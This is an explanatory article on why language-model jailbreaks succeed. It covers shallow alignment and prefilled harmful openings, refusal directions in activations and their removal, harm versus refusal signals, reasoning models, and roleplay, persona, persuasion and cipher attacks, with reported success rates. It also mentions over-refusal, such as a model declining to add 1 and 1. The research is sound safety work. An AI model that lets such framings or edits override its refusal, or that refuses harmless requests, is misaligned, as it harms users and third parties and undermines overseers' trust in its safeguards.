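The mathematics of training also suggests that a refusal's later tokens contribute less to the update than its early ones. The correction for a token shrinks as the probability the model already gives it approaches 1, and after the opening words of a refusal, the base model predicts much of the rest. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved that updates concentrate on early tokens if the base model is almost certain of the later ones. The two Llama models they measured gave later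 tokens probabilities of around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved that the training signal concentrates on the positions that determine an answer's harmfulness and vanishes after them.

An answer that has already begun is therefore much less protected. The probability of a complete harmful answer is

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

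Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing the chance that the model begins one, without reducing the chance that it continues one already begun. That protection is lost if someone else supplies the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Training the model to refuse even after a harmful opening cut the five-token rate to 2.8%, which supports the view that a cause of the failure was safety training that affected mainly the opening tokens.

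Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeated attempts work. A model that refuses once may still have a considerable chance of giving a harmful answer on another attempt, since one unusual opening token may be enough to lead it away from refusing. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, mapped the most likely continuations of 100 harmful requests on four small open-weight models and added up the probability of the harmful ones. All four models refused every request when they always chose the most likely token, yet the harmful probability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and only 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models. With the most effective of 18 known jailbreaks, it rose to 0.78 for Mistral and about 0.91 for the Qwen models, so how securely a model refuses a plain request is a poor guide to how it will respond to a jailbreak.

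Later work has revised the account in several ways:

- **Shallowness is not inevitable.** In *SAVeR²* (2026), safety training that used the model's reasoning kept the divergence high throughout answers to harmful requests while leaving it low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moved it from the opening words to a later step at which the model decides whether to answer.
- **Late in an answer, the model may still register harm.** *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into partly written answers. The activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. The information is present, but the model doesn't normally act on it.
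- **Depth alone isn't enough.** Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, and two safety-trained models went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. After the team trained one of them to recover from harmful openings of 50 tokens, supplying a 25-token opening succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but a 25-token passage placed at a random point in a refusal still succeeded 18.4% of the time.

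The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't establish that safety training changes only a model's style. Much of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, because the measurement requires access to the base version and the token probabilities.

### Where the explanations overlap and differ

Each explanation fits some failures better than others, and different results would count against it.

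| Explanation | Failures it explains best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Roleplay; instructions about how an answer should open or be worded | The jailbreak works equally well after the conflicting instruction is removed |
| Mismatched generalization | Encodings and unfamiliar formats | Refusals learned on a few kinds of input carry over to very different kinds |
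| Shallow alignment | Harmful openings supplied to the model; success after many attempts | Supplied openings work just as well after safety training has changed later tokens |

Asking for an agreeable opening fits two rows of the table. Competing objectives explains why the model writes the opening, and shallow alignment explains why it then continues instead of refusing. Shallow alignment can also be seen as a case of mismatched generalization, in which refusal training doesn't carry over to partial answers because safety data contain so few harmful beginnings that end in refusal. But shallow alignment does little to explain why the model doesn't refuse an encoded request at the start.

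Jailbreaks that use unfinished sentences bear on all three explanations. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) rewrote harmful questions as sentences for the model to complete. This made every model they tested easier to jailbreak, although newer models were more resistant. The models tended to finish the sentence with harmful content and only then refuse. Completing the sentence coherently seems to be an objective that competes with refusing. When the researchers trained a Llama model to refuse such prompts, it improved clearly on one of the phrasings used in training but got worse on most of the phrasings that weren't, as mismatched generalization would predict. The simplest version of shallow alignment doesn't easily explain the late refusals, because a model whose safety training affected only the first few tokens should rarely refuse after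 completing a harmful sentence.

None of the explanations predicts exactly which jailbreaks will work on a given model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small base models, covering 25 collections of pretraining data with three separate pretraining runs on each. They did this twice per base model, changing only the order of the examples, and tested all 150 results on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt:

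| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Random differences between runs, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, affected which jailbreaks worked much more than the choice of data did. When two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both in only 27% of comparisons. The choice of data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation. Even models trained on different data had much in common, with a correlation of 0.779. The general explanations may account for what the models share, but the rest depends on what a particular network happened to learn.

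## How refusal is represented inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can record the numbers it computes while processing a request and look for patterns that come before a refusal. In 2024, researchers found a simple pattern in many open-weight models that they could change to turn refusal on or off. Later studies found that this pattern is only part of the mechanism, and that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

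### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to the list. The layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. The model predicts the next token from the list that leaves the final layer.

Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, the several thousand numbers in a model's activations mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If a direction represents positive sentiment, for example, the activations for a glowing review should lie further along it than those for a hostile one.

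### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

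r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that there were two requests of each kind:

| Request | Activations | Position along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| Harmful B | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Harmless A | (0, 2) | 1.2 |
| Harmless B | (2, 0) | 1.6 |

Subtracting the harmless average, (1, 1), from the harmful average, (5, 4), gives r = (4, 3). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.8, 0.6). The position of any point (x, y) along r is 0.8x + 0.6y, which separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones in this example.

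A difference between averages doesn't show that a model uses the direction when it refuses. Harmful requests also mention weapons and crimes more often than harmless ones, so the direction might only reflect that vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed the effect on the model's behaviour.

In one test, they removed the component along r from every activation while the model processed harmful requests. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should stop refusing. In the other test, they added r to the activations for harmless requests. In the two-number example, this would move the harmless average from (1, 1) to (5, 4), the harmful average. If the direction is enough to cause refusal, the model should start refusing harmless requests.

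The team tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and both predictions held in all of them. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous.

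Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, so the removal hadn't simply damaged the models. Scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA fell slightly. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

The size of the effect varied on another set of 159 harmful requests. Removing the direction from Qwen 7B gave an attack success rate of 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 22.6% with its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and 79.9% without it. Text in the input can therefore preserve some refusals even after the direction is removed.

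The experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for this effect, and they acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead.

### From one direction to a cone

Subtracting averages produces one direction for each point in the network where activations are recorded, so the method isn't well suited to finding several directions that work in different ways. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation. They started from random directions and adjusted each one step by step so that adding more of it would make refusal more likely, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

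The search found whole regions of directions that met these goals. Each region was a cone, which contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions that form the edges of the cone. With three edges, the cone is like the corner of a room and includes every direction that points from the corner into the room. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of one edge would work against the others.

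Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As they added dimensions to a cone, more of the sampled directions had little effect, though the increase was slower in larger models. One likely reason is that larger models have more room for separate directions. The activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model contain 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

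The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers can mix them, and removing one of a perpendicular pair did weaken the other in later layers. The team therefore searched for directions that left each other unchanged at every layer, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction obtained from averages. This is good evidence of more than one mechanism, although the team optimised all of the directions towards the same example answers, which may have kept it from finding others.

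Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things a language model can't do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and the safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

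Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers added more, refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased at about the same rate. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. They also analyzed smaller components within the activations and found that many kinds of refusal share some core components, while other components are specific to a subject or style. If each direction strongly affects the shared components, that could explain why such different directions have such similar effects. The single direction reported in 2024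 is therefore better understood as an effective way to control refusal than as a full description of how a model refuses.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi's method compares harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. In such data, harm and refusal always occur together, so the resulting direction could represent either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two using requests the model had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one.

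One study examined activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last marker before the answer. At the first point, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model would go on to answer lay near other harmful requests. At the second point, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, and the same request had moved closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. The reverse happened in over-refusal, where the model refused some harmless requests even though their activations had first grouped with those of other harmless requests.

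Zhao and colleagues then calculated a separate harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. Adding either this or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another test to distinguish their effects. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Models usually answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

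The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request, since a general push towards refusal wouldn't produce an affirmative reply. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves this assessment alone, because that direction may simply favour negative words, which would keep the reply at "No" even if the assessment had changed. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work by prompting words of refusal directly.

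The harm signal is also more durable than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed but their internal harm signal stayed largely the same.

### Which signal survives a jailbreak

Users of a hosted model can't edit its activations directly, but they can change them through the wording of their prompts. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. They tested it on Qwen 1.8B with 128 requests that the model normally refused. The suffix reduced the activity of the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length left it strongly active. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the request, but they attended mostly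 to the suffix when it was present.

Other jailbreaks affect the two signals differently. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful examples of three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows both signals before the answer began and the harm signal during the answer's first 32 tokens.

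| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

The persona attack is consistent with the model detecting harm but not refusing, as Chowdhury and colleagues found for roleplay. The coding attack looks more like a failure to detect the harm at all, which mismatched generalization would predict for an unfamiliar format.

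The rewriting attack is harder to explain because the refusal direction was active just before the model gave a harmful answer, so an active direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues measured the direction in a late layer where harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart, and it may have less control over behaviour there.

In two of the three attacks, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing harmful text, regardless of how strong it had been when the model read the request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found something similar in diffusion language models, which refine many parts of an answer together instead of writing it strictly from left to right. A classifier that read these models' internal states for the answer gave harmful answers a median score of 0.998 out of 1 and refusals of harmless requests a median of 0.008. The classifier was therefore mainly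 detecting harm rather than refusal, but refusal probably affected some scores too, because about a tenth of the refusals of harmless requests scored above 0.9.

The harm signal is easiest to study when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer, because the request stays the same and the words that follow it can't alter the activations the model has already computed for it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested this attack on several small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the attack and 3 with it. The harm signal was still strong for the requests it answered. A probe trained to detect harm from the activations at the end of the request gave them an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

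Kwon then added the harm direction back while the model was answering. Adding it over the first half of the examined part of the answer restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it over the whole part. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. The decision whether to refuse could therefore still change for a short time after the answer began, which adds detail to the account of shallow alignment.

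The supplied opening seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text consistently, which overrides the harm signal, rather than by disabling a special safety mechanism. When Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the supplied words, harmful content fell from 64% to 25% even in a base model with no safety training.

### Linking harm to refusal

If jailbreaks work by separating the two signals, training a model to keep them together should make it harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues tested this with HARC, a training method that raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones. It does this at the end of the prompt and during the answer, so the model can still refuse if the harm becomes apparent only while it is writing.

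HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals reduced the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, so part of the improvement came from the data. But ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, from 10.9% to 23.9%, whereas HARC lowered them to 3.5%. That difference is better evidence that linking the signals helps than the fall in attack success alone.

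HARC helped least against requests disguised as coding tasks. The success rate of these requests on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, probably because the training can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one where it is nearly absent. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, HARC reduced the success rate of this attack from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the other three attacks in the comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time after training.

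Chua and colleagues tested only static attacks, not attackers who know about the link and try to suppress both signals at once. They found that someone with access to the parameters could undo the protection by retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples. Other methods, such as circuit breakers, also work on a model's internal signals.

### Refusal in reasoning models

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, there are more points at which refusal can be determined. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open-weight models write up to five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning were much more alike than answers that shared only the prompt, so the reasoning affected whether the model refused. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost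 fixed once the reasoning was complete.

The team examined prompts that a model could either refuse or answer, depending on its reasoning. In a small Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and small changes in its wording could turn a refusal into an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model to reason about written safety policies.

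Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four tested models that write out their reasoning, but less reliably than in models that don't. It also reduced the four models' scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Refusal seems to be more closely tied to other abilities in these models.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a refusal depends on activations and how much on written reasoning. They used the same small Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They shifted its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning.

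| Activations | Written reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Shifted | Original | 39% |
| Shifted | None | 70% |
| Shifted | Newly written during the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the shifted model | 48% |

When the original reasoning was kept, the model still refused many requests after its activations had been changed. The last row shows that reasoning alone can also weaken refusal, since the unaltered model answered almost half of the requests when given reasoning from the altered one. These results come from one model, and the team didn't identify which statements in the reasoning were responsible.

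The refusal signal can also disappear at the end of reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning of several models. In poorly defended models, the refusal score rose and stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In better-defended models, it fell little or not at all. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, reduced attack success rates to below 10%.

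Yang and colleagues describe reasoning that supports refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues describe a refusal that vanishes as reasoning ends, even though Yin's models included the one Yang used. The choice of requests can explain this difference, because Yang's team kept only requests that the model refused, while Yin's team was studying its failures to refuse. High scores from Yin's probe during the reasoning may also have partly reflected recognition of harm instead of an intention to refuse, because its training examples contrasted refusals of harmful requests with ordinary answers to harmless ones.

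### What a single direction leaves out

A direction describes an activation linearly, as a sum of its numbers with fixed weights. Researchers can use a direction to detect a signal or change behaviour without learning how the network calculated the signal or what later layers do with it. Kwon tried to predict from the activations of Qwen models whether they would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single direction scored no more than 0.73, while a probe that could weigh all the dimensions scored about 0.85. None of the single directions could control the decision. Information about refusal was available in these models but spread across dimensions.

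*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) builds a theory of repeated jailbreak attempts on the simplifying assumption that a single flat boundary separates safe from unsafe text inside a model. The theory correctly predicted success rates for numbers of attempts well beyond those used to fit it. This supports it as a model of success rates, but other internal arrangements could produce the same rates.

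Much of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but some of it extends to larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues found that harm and refusal separate at about the same relative depth in the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that signals of harm are readable in the strongest models.

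A harm signal partly separate from refusal is more likely to carry over to the strongest commercial models than a single direction that controls refusal. Those models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, usually reason before answering, and have had more training against jailbreaks. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had room for more refusal directions, and the models that reason in writing were harder to control through a single one.

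## Roleplay, personas and persuasion

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain language and change only the text around it. A user may give the model a character to play, place the request in a story, claim to be a professional or offer a good reason for asking. Pretraining text is full of characters who stay in role and experts who help colleagues, so the added text can make an answer a more likely continuation than a refusal. The added text also contains instructions that compete with the model's training to refuse.

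### From "Do Anything Now" to persuasion

The "Do Anything Now" prompts told ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites during ChatGPT's first year. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted these jailbreaks had posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

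The team tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on six models, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibited. On average, GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. The rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions included legal advice and political campaigning, which the model mostly answered. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the most effective jailbreak reached 100%.

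OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 reduced the jailbreaks' average success rate to 10.3%, but it answered the questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as before. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside a blocked prompt. The new defence had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreak prompts instead of the harm. Changing some words in the most successful remaining jailbreak raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

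Attackers can also tailor personas to the kind of misuse they want. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had GPT-4 invent characters likely to go along with each of 43 kinds of misuse and write prompts instructing the target model to play them. With these personas, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open-weight Vicuna-33B. The true rates were probably higher, because the automated grader missed about a third of the harmful answers.

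Part of these increases came from innocuous questions, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, where the persona added harmful opinions rather than overcoming a refusal. The method worked best for xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, where a character's point of view can supply most of the harmful content. The results are weaker evidence about technical instructions, which also require knowledge.

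Persuasion can jailbreak a model without a character or story. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with them. At least one rewritten version succeeded for 92% of 50 harmful requests on Llama-2 7B and GPT-4, and for 94% on GPT-3.5. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer received the grader's highest score for harmfulness. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, and threats were generally less effective. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) later sorted these techniques into six groups, including appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency.

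Those rates were measured with up to 400 attempts per request. With a limit of 120, the rate for GPT-4 was 88%. If attempts were independent, a success chance of less than 2% each would be enough to produce that rate. Zeng and colleagues suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied after fewer attempts than GPT-3.5. At 120 attempts, however, persuasion had succeeded on 44 requests with GPT-4 and 43 with GPT-3.5.

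Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models to personas, but it gave no harmful answers to the persuasive prompts within 120 attempts per request. The two studies used different requests and grading rules, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model's resistance to one kind of framing seems to be a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

### How recent models respond

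Frames still help jailbreak some current models. The combinations on FAR.AI's leaderboard could include personas and false claims of authority, but they also used other techniques, so the results don't show how much the frames contributed.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that classic persuasion principles raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. The team's more rigorous follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason before answering. Persuasion again raised compliance across 126,000 conversations. These three are their developers' smaller models, and an objectionable request, such as one for an insult, can be much milder than a request about weapons. *Moral Combat* (2026) found that presenting a harmful request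 as a moral duty also made jailbreaks more successful.

### Which parts of a roleplay frame matter

Chowdhury and colleagues studied what each part of a roleplay jailbreak does. They used four open-weight models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and form. They also wrote four professional frames: threat research, military intelligence, security testing and history. Depending on the model and the test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but no more than 10.4% on average when a frame was added.

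The team divided each frame into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination on about half of the requests. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

| Parts of the frame present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
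| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part had a large effect alone. Adding the scenario to a plain request raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already had the closing instructions raised the rate by about 39 points. A model could therefore learn to resist each part separately and still fail when they appear together.

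In the full four-model test, the automated graders' labels were uncertain for roughly one in six answers. Even if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still increase harmful answers, but the additional effect of the persona could disappear or reverse.

### Where roleplay interrupts refusal

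To see whether the models still registered the harm, Chowdhury and colleagues compared average activations for harmful requests with those for their harmless counterparts. They did this at the request itself and at the markers just before the answer. If r is the difference between the two averages without roleplay and d is the difference with it, then

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. Suppose that r is (4, 3). If roleplay changes the difference to (3.5, 2), the score is 20/25, or 0.8. If it changes the difference to (1, −0.5), the score is 2.5/25, or 0.1.

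The real scores on AdvBench were close to these. They are averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | At the request, when roleplay removed the refusal | Before the answer, when roleplay removed the refusal | Before the answer, when the model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
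| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | no such cases |

Roleplay appears to weaken what Chowdhury and colleagues call the "safety relay", the link between the request and the start of the answer. The difference between harmful and harmless requests mostly survived at the request but had nearly vanished by the start of the answer. More of it remained when the model still refused.

The high scores at the request are less surprising than they look, because instructions that come after the request can't change the activations already computed for it. The scores before the answer are more informative because they differ between requests a model refused and those it didn't.

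Changing the activations just before the answer also changed whether the models refused. When the team added back what roleplay had removed, using the best layer and strength for each frame, Llama refused every AdvBench request that roleplay had got it to answer. The figures were at least 92% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the same change raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points with the security-testing frame but by only 0.2 with the military one. The team chose the layers and strengths using the same requests it tested them on, so the results show that changing activations at this point can control refusal but probably overstate how reliably it does so.

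To find which parts of Llama were responsible, the team ran each request with and without a given part of the frame and copied the outputs of selected components from one run to the other. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads with those from a run without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the closing instructions, the most influential component was a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Replacing its output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing the outputs of three other attention heads cut them by 29.5 points.

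These components influence refusal, but Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't establish how they work together, and the complete route from recognising harm to refusing remains unknown. They tested whether the feed-forward module acts through the three heads by restoring the heads' original outputs, and the module's effect didn't change. They also tested whether the scenario heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but the results depended too much on the exact wording.

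### Noticing the harm and answering anyway

The evidence favours the view that these models register the harm in a roleplay request and answer anyway. The persona attack that Chua and colleagues studied fits this pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite work in which models acknowledged the safety risk in their written reasoning and then complied. However, the scores describe average differences between groups of requests, so they can't show that a model registered the harm in every case. The view also doesn't fit the innocuous questions in the persona study, where there was little harm to notice until the character answered.

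The pattern extends beyond the smallest models. With the security-testing frame, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and its scores fell from 0.74 when measured at the request to 0.07 when measured before the answer. Turning on reasoning hardly helped Qwen3, which still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the AdvBench requests under roleplay, compared with 97.4% without reasoning.

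### Legitimate fiction and professional context

Fiction and professional context are often legitimate, so a model that ignored them would be less useful. Novelists need convincing villains, and a security engineer may have good reason to ask how an attack works. Current models may already sacrifice some of this usefulness. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models portrayed 800 characters, from moral paragons to villains, and found that the portrayals got steadily worse as the characters became less moral. *RoleCDE* (2026) found that models playing a role tended to make the conventionally moral choice when it conflicted with the role's values, even when the prompt stated the role explicitly.

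Sensitivity to roles can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models roles such as mother or judge and had critics with assigned roles review their answers. This reduced DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers on a set of jailbreak prompts from 81.4% to 3.6%. Training a model to disregard roles would remove this benefit as well as the risk.

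The objection is strong for villains' dialogue and general explanations, but much weaker for instructions that would work outside the story. A usable recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous in a novel, and a model usually can't check whether the person asking is a chemist. A sensible test is whether the answer would still be acceptable if the story were a pretext or the claimed job were false. That test allows most fiction, but it is harder to apply in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same information.

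### Why training struggles to remove these attacks

Safety training has to teach a model to follow a frame in most conversations and override it in a few, even though the two kinds can look almost identical. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories. A model trained to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak would therefore reject many harmless requests, as the refusal to add 1 and 1 illustrates.

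Developers also have no fixed list of frames to train against, because new characters and reasons are easy to invent. The effect of a persuasion technique depends on the subject. Zeng and colleagues found that logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern. They concluded that blocking particular techniques wouldn't be enough. Automatically rewording the prompts before they reached GPT-4 still left a success rate of 60%, probably because a paraphrase keeps the argument that made the prompt persuasive.

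Strengthening refusal inside the model can have the same drawback. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to counteract the scenario, harmful answers fell, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Training on harmful and harmless requests in the same frame would be more selective, because the frame alone couldn't determine the answer. The model would then have to rely on the harm it already detects in the request.

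## Encodings, rare languages and changes of style

Some jailbreaks change a harmful request itself but keep its meaning, whereas roleplay and persuasion change the text around it. An attacker can put the request into a cipher, translate it into a rare language, show it as a picture of text, rephrase it in the past tense or turn it into a poem. All of these rely on mismatched generalization, in which a model understands a form of input that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may be able to read a picture of text even though it learned to refuse mainly from typed requests.

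### Ciphers and rare languages

Wei and colleagues had found with Base64 that models that decode better are easier to jailbreak. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) provided a further test by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about crime written in several ciphers. Human reviewers checked 50 answers per cipher for fluency and relevance. GPT-4 then graded the safety of the answers to 199 requests.

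| Form of the English request | Sensible answers, GPT-3.5 | Sensible answers, GPT-4 | Unsafe answers, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
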